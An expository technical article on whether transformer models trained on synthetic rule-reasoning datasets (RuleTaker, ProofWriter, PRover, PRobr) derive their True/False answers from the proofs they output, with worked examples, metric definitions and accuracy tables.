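# Answer–proof inconsistency in transformers trained on synthetic rule-reasoning tasks

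## The rule-reasoning task, and how answers and proofs are scored

Rule-reasoning tasks test whether a language model can draw conclusions from a short list of facts and rules in plain English. A typical question gives a dozen or so sentences, such as "Bob is big" and "Big people are rough", followed by a statement, such as "Bob is rough". The model has to label the statement True or False. Researchers took up the task in 2020 to study deduction in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They soon asked for a proof along with the label, showing which facts and rules lead to the conclusion and how they connect.

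In *PROVER*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested the first system that gave both labels and proofs. On the hardest questions, it got 99.3% of the labels right but only 65.1% of the proofs. The model may have some way of answering that bypasses the proof it displays, the scoring may be harsher on proofs than on labels, or both. Separating these explanations takes some care over what the scores measure.

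### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, the first dataset of this kind. A program first generates a small random theory, which is a set of up to 16 facts and 9 rules in formal logic. Some theories describe people with attributes like "blue" or "kind", and others describe animals that also chase, eat or like one another. The program then applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new conclusions, and records how it reached each one. It picks questions from both these conclusions and statements it could not derive. Finally, it uses simple templates to turn everything into English.

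The program generates the logic before the English, so every question has a known label and, where a proof exists, gold proofs, which are the derivations the program found. A second program can score a model's proof without human judgment, by comparing it with the gold proofs or by checking each step against the rules. The worlds are also arbitrary, so a model can't learn from pretraining whether Charlie is quiet.

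The questions come in five sets of 100,000, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Depth is the length of the longest chain of rule applications in a proof, so a depth-0 question repeats a stated fact. Where a statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest. For example, one theory in the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, contains the facts that Harry is green, blue and red, and the rule that blue, red things are green. Harry being green can therefore be proved from the fact alone or by applying the rule. The entry lists both proofs, and the question has depth 0.

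*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) regenerated the data to fix some faults in the handling of negation, and produced two versions. In the closed-world version, anything the theory does not prove counts as false, so every statement is True or False. In the open-world version, a statement is Unknown if the theory proves neither it nor its negation, and a theory may contain explicit negative facts and conclusions.

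The closed-world reading implies negation as failure, which treats "not X" as true when X has no proof. This can clash with common sense. In an example from Clark and colleagues, a theory contains only the rule that a car without gas is not working. Nothing proves that the car has gas, so it follows that the car is not working.

### Charlie is quiet

Tafjord and colleagues illustrate the task with a theory about three people. These are its printed sentences, with shorter labels:

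- F1: Charlie is blue.
- F2: Charlie is big.
- F3: Erin is young.
- F4: Dave is white.
- R1: If someone is blue then they are kind.
- R2: Kind people are young.
- R3: If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- R4: If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

The question is "Charlie is quiet". Charlie is blue, so he is kind by R1 and therefore young by R2. He is also big, and by R3 big, young people are quiet. The answer is True, and the proof has depth 3 because it applies R1, R2 and R3 in sequence. The statement "Charlie is not quiet" is labeled False by the same proof.

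Dave's case is simpler. If these eight sentences are the whole theory, no rule applies to someone described only as white, so "Dave is quiet" is False in a closed world and Unknown in an open one.

The Erin example illustrates negation as failure. Erin is young, and the facts and rules don't prove that she is kind. In a closed world, that is enough to conclude "Erin is not kind", so R4 implies that she is big, and R3 then implies that she is quiet. In an open world, the missing proof doesn't establish that she is not kind, so R4 doesn't apply and "Erin is quiet" is Unknown.

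### Four outputs and the scores they earn

The outputs below are invented for illustration. Each responds to "Charlie is quiet", whose correct label is True.

| | Answer | Proof | Answer right? | Proof right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | F1 gives "kind" by R1; that gives "young" by R2; with F2, that gives "quiet" by R3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | True | F1 gives "kind" by R1; with F2, that gives "quiet" by R3 | yes | no, R3 needs "young" |
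| 3 | True | None | yes | no |
| 4 | False | the same proof as in output 1 | no | yes |

In ProofWriter, "None" means that no proof exists. Output 3 therefore contradicts itself, since a positive statement with no proof is False in a closed world and Unknown in an open one, never True. A reader can spot this contradiction, and the one in output 4, without knowing the right answer. The error in output 2 is harder to catch because the proof's conclusion agrees with the label, so a reader has to check what R3 requires to find it.

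Answer accuracy is the share of questions the model labels correctly. Proof accuracy is the share for which the model's proof exactly matches the gold proof, or any one of them if there are several. Full accuracy is the share that meets both criteria. All three definitions follow Saha and colleagues.

A proof is valid if every step follows from the theory and the earlier steps by a single application of the rule it names, so checking validity doesn't require a gold list. Without the single-application requirement, "Charlie is quiet" would be a valid one-line proof of itself, because it follows from the theory.

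Papers define these metrics differently. In *MULTIPROVER*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) kept the term "full accuracy" but required the answer and *every* gold proof to be correct, and under that definition PRover's score on the same dataset fell from 87.1% to 81.2%. It is unclear whether ProofWriter's "proof" scores also require a correct answer. Tafjord and colleagues describe the metric as an exact match of the proof graph, but they equate it with PRover's full accuracy and use PRover's full-accuracy figures for comparison, so their own proof scores may already be joint scores. The distinction hardly matters for PRover, because its proof accuracy and full accuracy on this data differ by at most 0.1 points at any depth.

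### The answer-by-proof table

Write *a* for answer accuracy, *p* for proof accuracy and *f* for full accuracy, all as fractions. Every question falls into one of four cells:

| | Proof matches | Proof does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | *f* | *a* − *f* | *a* |
| Answer wrong | *p* − *f* | 1 − *a* − *p* + *f* | 1 − *a* |
| Total | *p* | 1 − *p* | 1 |

The share of questions with a right answer but a wrong proof is *a* − *f*, where *a* is answer accuracy and *f* is the share of questions where both are right. The share with a right proof but a wrong answer is *p* − *f*, where *p* is proof accuracy. Subtracting the second share from the first gives *a* − *p*, the gap between the two accuracies. This gap therefore understates the share of right answers with wrong proofs whenever some questions have a right proof but a wrong answer.

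Some papers publish only *a* and *p*. Then *f* is not known exactly, but it cannot exceed the smaller of the two, and when they add up to more than 1 the two groups of questions must overlap by at least the excess:

max(0, *a* + *p* − 1) ≤ *f* ≤ min(*a*, *p*)

Subtracting gives the limits for the two mismatched cells:

- right answer, wrong proof: max(0, *a* − *p*) ≤ *a* − *f* ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *p*)
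- right proof, wrong answer: max(0, *p* − *a*) ≤ *p* − *f* ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *a*)

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives a matching proof for 800. Then between 150 and 200 questions have a right answer with a wrong proof, and between 0 and 50 have a wrong answer with a right proof. If the paper also reports that both were right on 790 questions, the exact counts are 160 with only the answer right, 10 with only the proof right, and 40 with both wrong.

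In that example the bounds are 50 questions apart, which is the number of wrong answers. The gap always equals the number of wrong answers when answers are more accurate than proofs and *a* + *p* is at least 1. Models in this literature often label more than 99% of questions correctly. If full accuracy isn't reported for such a model, the bounds still narrow it to a range of less than one percentage point.

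A more telling number is the rate of right answers among wrong proofs:

(*a* − *f*) / (1 − *p*)

In the example, the rate of right answers among wrong proofs is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The separate accuracies alone would only place it between 75% and 100%. The rate of right answers among right proofs, *f* / *p*, is 790 out of 800, or about 99%. If a model got its labels from its proofs, we would expect the labels to be less accurate when the proofs are wrong, so a small difference between the two rates is a reason to suspect that it doesn't. A small difference is not conclusive, partly because labels and proofs are not equally hard to get right by luck.

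### Guessing, and what exact match rejects

RuleTaker's test questions split evenly between True and False, so random guessing scores 50%. With Unknown as a third, equally common label, guessing scores about a third. Proofs have no comparable chance baseline, because a correct proof must contain the right subset of the theory's sentences and connect them with the right arrows. A theory of 19 sentences, a typical size in the deepest dataset, has more than half a million possible subsets.

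This alone creates a gap between answer accuracy and proof accuracy. If 65% of a model's proofs were right, and it took its answer from the proof in those cases and guessed true or false at random in the rest, it would score 82.5% on answers. The 17.5-point gap would not be evidence against the proofs' role in producing the answers, because the model used every correct proof.

Even random guessing may be too low a baseline for deep questions. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on depth-0 questions, and it scored 11.2% at depth 5. The model had learned to treat every unstated fact as false, while most deep questions concern facts that do follow. Reversing each of its answers would give a score of 88.8% without chaining any rules. A model could not use this policy across the whole test set, because it would fail on statements the theory does not support, but a high answer score at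 depth 5 is still weaker evidence of deduction than it looks.

Statements without a proof distort the comparison in the other direction. They make up about 8,000 of the roughly 20,000 questions in ProofWriter's version of the depth-5 test set, and their correct "proof" is the word "None". Tafjord and colleagues report identical answer and proof scores on these questions. An average over the whole set therefore makes proof-writing look easier than it is, so the figures for each depth are more informative.

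Exact match accepts different routes to the same conclusion, because the datasets list every gold proof, more than 3,000 of them for some questions. In the multiPRover data, the share of questions with more than one gold proof rises from 7.2% at depth 0 to 23.1% at depth 5. But exact match rejects any proof that includes unnecessary material. For example, a proof that Charlie is quiet scores zero if it also cites the fact that Dave is white, even though nothing in it is false and the conclusion follows.

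It is hard to say how often that happens. Saha and colleagues examined the depth-5 questions where PRover chose the wrong set of facts and rules. In 25% of them, the set contained every sentence in the gold proof plus extra ones, and an unknown share of these may be sound derivations with an unneeded sentence added. In 42%, the set lacked some gold sentences and had no extra ones, so these proofs appear to be truly incomplete.

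The alternative is to check the steps, as Saparov and He (2022) did in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Using their own synthetic dataset, PrOntoQA, they translated each sentence of a model's reasoning back into logic and tested whether it followed from what came before. They defined four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they allow. The strict version allows only one rule application at a time, with no detours. The "skip" version also lets a model omit an intermediate conclusion, for instance by going from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" without mentioning carnivores. The "broad" version also allows inferences that need an extra rule of logic, such as combining "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". The most permissive version accepts valid steps of either kind.

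The choice can change whether a proof is scored as valid. Output 2 in the table of examples is invalid because it misapplies R3. If the rule labels were removed, leaving only "Charlie is kind, so Charlie is quiet", it would pass under the "skip" standard, since the theory leads from the first statement to the second through R2.

Exact match can also be too lenient. PRover's proofs contain no intermediate conclusions, and they merge all uses of negation as failure into a single node. Such a proof can match the gold one without showing what the model concluded from each rule or which statement it assumed to be unprovable. To keep the comparison between ProofWriter and PRover fair, Tafjord and colleagues ignored ProofWriter's intermediate conclusions.

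### What it takes for a proof to cause an answer

Better scoring would still not settle the main question, which is whether a model computes its answers and proofs separately. Right answers and right proofs tend to occur together simply because easy theories make both easier to get right. A model could get both right on every question and still compute them separately.

Saying that the proof causes the answer means that the model computes the answer after the proof and from it, and that the answer changes when the proof changes. A proof written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so it is post hoc even if it is correct. Such a proof may resemble the network's internal computation, but that computation produced the answer, and the written proof is at best a report of it.

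Writing the proof first does not ensure that the label depends on it either, because a transformer can usually still use the theory and question when it produces the label. To test for this dependence, one can hold the theory and question fixed, alter the proof, and have the model answer again. In the Charlie example, one could replace the proof's last conclusion with "Charlie is not quiet". The label should then change from True to False if the model relies on its proof, but will stay True if the model works directly from the theory.

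An altered proof is unusual input for a model, and that alone might change the answer. It therefore helps to check that the answer changes in the direction the new proof indicates, and that it stays the same after edits that preserve the proof's meaning. The result will usually be a rate, because a model's answer may depend on its proof for some questions and not for others.

Clark and colleagues ran a similar intervention on RuleTaker, but they edited the theory; RuleTaker generates no proofs to edit. For 5,904 provable questions from theories without negation, they deleted each sentence of the theory in turn. When every gold proof needed the deleted sentence, the model's answer flipped from True to False 81% of the time, whereas a formal prover's answer would have flipped every time. When the sentence was irrelevant, the model's answer stayed the same in more than 99% of cases. The model's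 answers therefore depend, to a fair degree, on the sentences that a proof would use.

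## PRover: answer and proof predicted side by side

PRover computes its answer without using the proof, so altering the proof to see whether the answer changes would be pointless. Yet when its proof is right, its answer almost always is too, and Saha and colleagues cite this as evidence that the two outputs are consistent. PRover therefore shows how closely answers and proofs can agree when neither causes the other.

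### One encoder, three heads

Saha and colleagues built PRover on RoBERTa-large, a pretrained transformer with about 355 million parameters. RoBERTa-large turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and its layers mix information between tokens, so every vector can reflect the whole input. PRover's input is the theory followed by the question. The input starts with a special token that has no meaning of its own, and this token's vector serves as a summary of the input.

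Three small classifiers, called heads, take these vectors as input. The answer head takes the summary vector and outputs probabilities for True and False. It is identical to the RuleTaker model, which outputs only labels. The node head averages the vectors within each sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence belongs in the proof. It also estimates this probability for one extra node, which stands for negation as failure and gets its vector from the summary vector. The edge head takes each ordered pair of nodes and estimates the probability that the proof has an arrow from the first to the second. Its input includes the difference between the two vectors, which changes sign when the pair is reversed, so the head can learn which way an arrow points.

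Training minimizes the sum of three errors:

*L* = *L*(answer) + *L*(nodes) + *L*(edges)

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, which is large when a head gives the correct output a low probability. Each head learns only from its own term, but the encoder learns from all three. The edge term excludes arrows that no proof could contain, such as an arrow from a rule to a fact.

For "Charlie is quiet", the node head should pick two facts (F1 and F2) and three rules (R1, R2 and R3). Arrows may run only from a fact to a rule or from one rule to another. That leaves 12 possible arrows among these five nodes, 4 of them correct. An integer linear program, a standard method for finding the best combination of whole-number values under constraints, then selects the arrows. If φ is an arrow's probability and *e* is 1 when the graph includes the arrow and 0 when it doesn't, the program maximizes

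Σ [φ*e* + (1 − φ)(1 − *e*)]

Without constraints, this would include every arrow with a probability above 50%, but the program also requires a connected graph. It checks this by sending five units of flow into one node and letting each node drain one unit. All five can drain only if the arrows link every node. If the edge head gave the arrow from R2 to R3 a probability of only 40%, the graph would otherwise split in two, so the program would add the most probable arrow that joins the pieces.

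Saha and colleagues call the result a valid proof, but a connected graph can be invalid in the sense used here. For example, Output 2 in the earlier table goes straight from R1 to R3 and satisfies every constraint, even though R3 also requires "young".

The answer head plays no part in assembling the proof graph and receives nothing from the finished graph. When Saha and colleagues removed the connectivity requirement from the trained model, 57 proofs were disconnected and proof accuracy fell from 87.1% to 87.0%. Answer accuracy necessarily stayed at 99.3%. Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, later objected that systems like PRover and ProofWriter have access to the whole theory, so they may use sentences outside the proof they output. For PRover's labels, this objection is, if anything, too mild, because the proof cannot affect them.

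### Accuracy at each depth

Saha and colleagues trained PRover on about 70,000 questions with depths up to 5 and tested it on another 20,192. All figures below except the question counts are percentages. The last two columns are derived from the others.

| Depth | Questions | Answer | Right set of sentences | Proof | Full | Right answer, non-matching proof | Right answers among non-matching proofs |
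|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 5.9 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 98.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 14.0 | 92 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 18.6 | 95 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 98.8 | 77.7 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 26.4 | 96 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 34.2 | 98 |
| All | 20,192 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 12.2 | 95 |

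PRover's answer accuracy hardly changes with depth, while its proof accuracy falls by 33 points. At depth 5, 34.2% of questions (about 685) have a correct answer but a non-matching proof. Among all questions with non-matching proofs at this depth, 98% have correct answers, compared with about half expected from guessing.

Many of the failed proofs are near misses. At depth 5, PRover gets 6 of 7 arrows right on average. If each arrow independently had a 6 in 7 chance of being right, all seven would be right only 34% of the time. The actual figure is 65%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of proofs. In 10.9% of the depth-5 questions, nearly a third of the failures, PRover chose exactly the right sentences but linked them wrongly. Only one proof failed solely because an arrow pointed the wrong way.

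At least two explanations of the 34.2% would produce the same table. The encoder may carry out the deduction while the node and edge heads recover it incompletely, or the answer head may rely on cues that need no deduction.

### The consistency argument

Saha and colleagues considered having the model predict the answer from the proof, but kept the heads separate. They argued that the outputs are consistent anyway because full accuracy matches proof accuracy.

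Proof accuracy exceeds full accuracy only when a correct proof comes with a wrong answer, and only 0.7% of the answers are wrong, so the two figures could hardly have differed. Even if answer errors and proof errors were unrelated, the difference would be just 0.6 points.

The match contains some information because the reported difference is under 0.1 points. PRover gave about 141 wrong answers. If answer and proof errors were unrelated, about 123 of those answers would have come with correct proofs, but the rounded figures allow at most about 20. Wrong answers therefore tend to come with wrong proofs. The argument doesn't cover the other kind of mismatch, a right answer with a wrong proof, and PRover's answers are nearly always right even when its proofs are wrong.

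A better test needs a setting where PRover gets more answers wrong. One such setting is Birds-Electricity, a set of 5,270 questions about hand-written theories of birds and electric circuits. Almost all of its vocabulary is new to a model trained on the synthetic theories. Another is training on less data. Saha and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) went down to 1,000 in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*. In the table below, "full if unrelated" is answer accuracy times proof accuracy, which is the full accuracy to expect if answer errors and proof errors were independent.

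| PRover, by training and test set | Answer | Proof | Full | Full if unrelated | Right answers among matching proofs | Right answers among non-matching proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 questions, synthetic test | 99.3 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 86.5 | about 100 | 95 |
| 70,000 questions, Birds-Electricity | 86.5 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 69.8 | over 99 | 31 |
| 10,000 questions, synthetic test | 87.1 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 38.3 | 97 | 79 |
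| 1,000 questions, synthetic test | 51.3 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 54 | 50 |

On Birds-Electricity, answer errors and proof errors are strongly associated. Full accuracy is almost 11 points higher than it would be if the errors were unrelated, and only 31% of the non-matching proofs come with a correct answer. Someone who saw only these scores might well conclude that PRover gets its answers from its proofs.

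With 1,000 training questions, the answers are close to chance and barely more accurate when the proof is right. Sun and colleagues attribute this weak association to the separate modules making independent errors when data is scarce. The architecture is the same in the first and last rows, so the consistency in the first row must come from training.

### How separate heads fail together

The natural explanation is that all three heads depend on the same encoder, so if it represents a question badly, the answer and the proof are both likely to be wrong. Questions that are hard for one head also tend to be hard for the others.

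A toy model with no link between the heads reproduces the Birds-Electricity scores. In this model, 80% of the questions are easy, and both outputs are always right on them. On the other 20%, the answer is right a third of the time and the proof is always wrong. Answer accuracy is then 86.7%, and proof accuracy and full accuracy are both 80%.

The toy model requires some hard questions on which the answers are less accurate than guesses. This would happen if the encoder systematically made a mistake such as treating unprovable statements as provable. That mistake flips the label and also makes the proof wrong, because the gold proof for an unprovable statement in this data shows the shallowest failed branch of the search and usually contains only rules.

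Results from a related system fit this account. *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBR, which also predicts the answer from RoBERTa's summary vector. It uses the same vector to predict whether the statement has a proof at all, then builds the proof one node at a time, starting from the question. On the largest set of circuit questions, IBR answered all 1,206 provable ones correctly. Its overall scores imply that on the 3,018 unprovable ones it got about 78% of the answers and 77% of the proofs right, and that when it got one wrong, it nearly always got the other wrong too. Because IBR fixes its answer before it starts the proof, the proof can't have caused the wrong answers.

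### What proof training does for the answers

Proofs can still influence answers during training. The node and edge losses change the encoder's weights and may lead it to represent which sentences bear on the question, information the answer head can then use. This influence ends with training, and it doesn't make any particular answer depend on the proof shown with it.

Saha and colleagues looked for such an effect by training PRover on shallow questions and testing it on the full range of depths. The table compares its answers with those of RuleTakers, Clark and colleagues' models, which predict only labels. The last column is the score of a hypothetical model that is always right at the depths it trained on and right half the time at the others.

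| Deepest training questions | RuleTakers, answer | PRover, answer | PRover, proof | Perfect on seen depths, coin flip on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.1 | 89.7 |

PRover leads by 15 points when trained at depth 0, 10 at depth 1 and 6 at depth 2. Saha and colleagues attribute this lead to the extra supervision from proofs and a built-in bias toward proof-based predictions.

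Most of PRover's 15-point lead over the RuleTakers model after depth-0 training could come from avoiding one mistake. The RuleTakers model labels every unstated fact false, which makes it far worse than chance on deep questions, while PRover's 68.7% is only 3 points above coin flipping. The 6-point gain after depth-2 training is better evidence of generalization, because there PRover clearly beats coin flipping.

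The comparison is also confounded because Clark and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exam questions, while PRover was trained without this step. A clean test would train PRover with and without the proof losses and keep everything else the same.

Saha and colleagues repeated Clark and colleagues' deletion test with PRover. For 78.1% of the questions, the sentences whose deletion flipped the answer were exactly the essential ones, meaning those present in every gold proof, compared with 74.5% for RuleTakers. The share of essential sentences detected barely rose, from 86.9% to 87.2%. Proof training therefore seems to have made the answers only slightly more sensitive to essential sentences.

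Conversely, there is no sign that training on answers affects proof accuracy. When Qu and colleagues trained IBR without its answer loss, proof accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 93.5% for the full system.

### PRobr: an answer computed from the proof

Sun and colleagues criticized PRover because the proof plays no explicit part in predicting the answer. Their own system, PRobr, uses the same encoder but scores answers and proofs jointly. It first predicts nodes and edges, much as PRover does, and then computes the probability of each answer *a* given that proof:

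*P*(*a* | proof) ∝ Φ(*a*) · ∏ Φᵢ(*vᵢ*, *a*) · ∏ Φᵢⱼ(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*, *eᵢⱼ*, *a*)

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is in the proof and 0 if not, and *eᵢⱼ* is defined the same way for the arrow from sentence *i* to sentence *j*. The network computes a score Φ for every combination of values. The proof determines which of these scores enter the product, so a different proof can lead to a different answer.

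It doesn't have to, though. The first factor depends only on the summary vector. The others come from sentence vectors that already reflect the whole theory and question, so they can favor the right answer whichever sentences the proof includes.

Whether the gap between answer and proof accuracy narrows depends on the test:

| Training and test | PRover, answer / proof | PRobr, answer / proof | PRover's gap | PRobr's gap |
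|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, depth 5 | 99.3 / 65.1 | 100 / 72.2 | 34.2 | 27.8 |
| 10,000 questions, all depths | 87.1 / 44.0 | 99.9 / 72.4 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| Trained to depth 1, all depths | 73.7 / 63.8 | 97.7 / 63.9 | 9.9 | 33.8 |
| Full training, Birds-Electricity | 86.5 / 80.7 | 96.3 / 79.3 | 5.8 | 17.0 |

At depth 5, PRobr's gap is smaller because its proofs are better. But all of its non-matching proofs come with correct answers, so its answers are no more sensitive to proof errors than PRover's. In the last two rows, PRobr's answers improve greatly while its proofs stay about the same, so the gap grows.

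One of Sun and colleagues' ablations suggests why. PRobr normally learns to answer from its own predicted proofs, including the wrong ones, but they also trained a variant to answer from gold proofs. With only about 700 training questions, both versions matched the gold proof on 21.6% of the test questions, but the standard version got 88.2% of the answers right and the variant only 53.4%. When the predicted proof didn't match the gold proof, the standard version was right 87% of the time and the variant 41%. When it did match, the variant was right 99% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if the variant relied on the proof and the standard version had learned to answer without it.

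The 21.6% is suspicious because, by Qu and colleagues' counts, it is exactly the share of the test set made up of unprovable statements at depth 0. Both versions may have been producing the same trivial proof for almost every question. If so, the proof carried almost no information, and the standard version must have based its answers on something else. Sun and colleagues didn't edit proofs to test the dependence directly. With full training, both versions score 99.9% on the synthetic test, but the variant is still about 10 points behind on Birds-Electricity.

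### Better proofs without a link

Later systems improved the proofs without connecting them to the answer. Saha and colleagues' multiPRover outputs up to three proofs for each question but still predicts the answer with a separate head. It got 99.5% of the answers right, and its best version raised the stricter, all-proofs full accuracy from PRover's 81.2% to 85.5%. Having multiple proofs also makes it harder to treat a proof as an explanation of the answer. One of their examples has three correct proofs, one that just cites a stated fact and two that are longer derivations. Listing all three doesn't show which, if any, resembles the computation that produced the label.

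Tafjord and colleagues report that ProofWriter gets about 9 percentage points more proofs right than PRover on PRover's own test data. IBR also does well, with 99.6% of answers and 81.7% of proofs correct at depth 5. This gap of 17.9 points between answer and proof accuracy is about half of PRover's and 10 points smaller than PRobr's, even though PRobr is the only one of these three models (IBR, PRover and PRobr) whose answer can depend on the proof.

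## ProofWriter in one pass: the answer written before the proof

PRobr has a path from proof to answer and still seems to answer without using it. The simplest version of ProofWriter has no such path, because it writes the answer first. Tafjord and colleagues call this version All-At-Once: the model writes an answer and then a complete proof, in a single string of text. (Their other version derives the proof one step at a time and takes the answer from it.)

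### One string of text

All-At-Once is a fine-tuned copy of T5-11B, a pretrained transformer with 11 billion parameters that takes text as input and writes text as output. It has no separate heads for answers, sentences and arrows. The input is the question and the numbered sentences of the theory. For "Charlie is quiet", with the short labels F1 to R4 for the theory's sentences, the correct output is essentially this:

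```
answer = True; proof = # R3%c1 & F2 # R2%c2 # R1%c3 F1;
with c1: Charlie is quiet. c2: Charlie is young. c3: Charlie is kind.
```

The proof is in Polish notation, which puts each operator before the items it applies to and so needs no brackets. The sign # introduces a rule, followed by whatever satisfies its condition, while & joins two conditions and % attaches a name to the rule's conclusion. In the string, R3 derives c1 from F2 and c2, R2 derives c2 from c3, and R1 derives c3 from F1.

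This is roughly the reverse of how a person would work. The string starts with R3, the last rule to apply, and the English text of the conclusions comes after the whole tree. Someone deducing that Charlie is quiet would need "Charlie is kind" at the start, but the model writes it at the very end. So even within the proof, the written conclusions cannot help the model choose its rules.

One of Tafjord and colleagues' examples requires a proof of depth 5. The tiger chases the lion, so the tiger is big, and therefore it visits the dog. Because it visits the dog, it chases the dog, so it is not red. Therefore the lion, which visits the tiger, is not nice. The model outputs "True" before any of the five rules in the proof.

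### Why later words cannot affect the answer

T5 has two parts. An encoder reads the theory and question as a whole, and a decoder then writes the output one token at a time. As Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the decoder has a causal mask, which prevents each position from drawing on any later one. The probability of an output with proof tokens *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is then a product:

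*P*(answer, proof | input) = *P*(answer | input) · ∏ *P*(*pₜ* | input, answer, *p*₁ … *pₜ*₋₁)

The first factor contains no proof tokens. The mask also applies during training, when the gold answer and gold proof are both available, so the model can't learn to use the proof to predict the answer. But every proof token can depend on the answer, so any influence between the two outputs runs from the answer to the proof.

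The proof can still affect the answer through the decoding method, which picks tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding, which Raffel and colleagues use in their baseline, takes the most probable token at each step, so it settles the answer before generating any of the proof. Other methods look for the most probable string overall. Suppose a model gives True a probability of 55% and False 45%, but its best proof after True has a probability of 30%, while "None" after False has 99%. Greedy decoding outputs True, but a search over whole strings outputs False, because 0.45 × 0.99 is larger than 0.55 × 0.30. Tafjord and colleagues don't specify their decoding method. Even with a whole-string search, the answer would depend on the probability the model assigns to a proof, not on whether the answer follows from the proof's steps.

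The output order also doesn't show whether the network carries out something like the proof internally before it writes "True". In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) studied smaller T5 models that answer commonsense questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another, and that output each label together with an explanation in ordinary English. They point out that a large model could learn to produce good labels and good explanations without sharing any information between the two. Their two tests nevertheless found an association. Noise in the input tended to damage labels and explanations to a similar degree, and similar parts of the input mattered to both. They treat this association as necessary for a faithful explanation, but it is not sufficient, because a model can rely on the same words for both outputs and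 process them differently for each.

The argument from word order holds only for models that write from left to right. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts from a fully masked output and first fills in the positions it is most confident about. On grade-school math problems, LLaDA got about 55% right whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. The left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B got only about 23% right when it had to answer first, so it evidently needs written steps for much of that arithmetic. All-At-Once answers before it has written any steps, and on questions of familiar depth it doesn't seem to need them.

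### Familiar and unfamiliar depths

Tafjord and colleagues trained one set of models on questions up to depth 5 and another on questions up to depth 3, with separate models for the closed-world and open-world data. They tested all the models on questions up to depth 5. Each cell below gives answer accuracy, then proof accuracy, in percent.

| Depth | Trained to 5, closed | Trained to 5, open | Trained to 3, closed | Trained to 3, open |
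|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 99.4 / 99.4 |
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 1 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 100 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| 2 | 99.9 / 98.3 | 99.9 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 99.8 / 98.8 |
| 3 | 100 / 95.8 | 100 / 96.9 | 99.2 / 93.4 | 99.8 / 94.5 |
| 4 | 100 / 93.1 | 99.9 / 94.8 | 95.4 / 69.9 | 99.3 / 71.4 |
| 5 | 99.9 / 89.3 | 100 / 91.4 | 72.9 / 27.4 | 93.7 / 35.1 |
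| All | 99.6 / 97.2 | 99.7 / 98.0 | 96.6 / 88.9 | 99.0 / 90.2 |

When trained to depth 5, ProofWriter shows a milder form of PRover's pattern. Its answers are almost perfect at every depth, but its proofs become less accurate as they get longer. When it is trained only to depth 3, proof accuracy falls sharply at depth 4 and is very low at depth 5. Answer accuracy drops much less, especially in the open world.

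The next table gives the bounds on mismatched outputs for the roughly 2,000 depth-5 questions. It also includes T5-large (770 million parameters), which Tafjord and colleagues trained to depth 3 in the same way.

| Model, at depth 5 | Answer | Proof | Right answer, non-matching proof | Right answers among non-matching proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, trained to 5, closed | 99.9 | 89.3 | 10.6–10.7 | 99–100 |
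| T5-11B, trained to 5, open | 100 | 91.4 | 8.6 | 100 |
| T5-11B, trained to 3, closed | 72.9 | 27.4 | 45.5–72.6 | 63–100 |
| T5-11B, trained to 3, open | 93.7 | 35.1 | 58.6–64.9 | 90–100 |
| T5-large, trained to 3, closed | 92.3 | 12.4 | 79.9–87.6 | 91–100 |
| T5-large, trained to 3, open | 98.9 | 24.4 | 74.5–75.6 | 99–100 |

The range in the third row is wide because the model gets many answers wrong. The true figure is probably close to 45.5%. If Tafjord and colleagues' proof score requires a right answer, as their description suggests, the figure is exactly 45.5%. If it doesn't, the figure could be higher only if the model sometimes writes the wrong label and then a perfect proof that contradicts it.

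Right proofs may also come almost entirely with right answers. If so, 37.6% of the right answers at depth 5 have a matching proof in the closed world (27.4 out of 72.9), and 37.5% in the open world (35.1 out of 93.7). At depth 4 the shares are 73% and 72%. The open-world model's better proof scores at depth 5 would then reflect only its better answers, because the two models would be about equally likely to write a matching proof once the label is right. The similar shares could be a coincidence, but they are what one would expect if a wrong label leads the model into a wrong proof.

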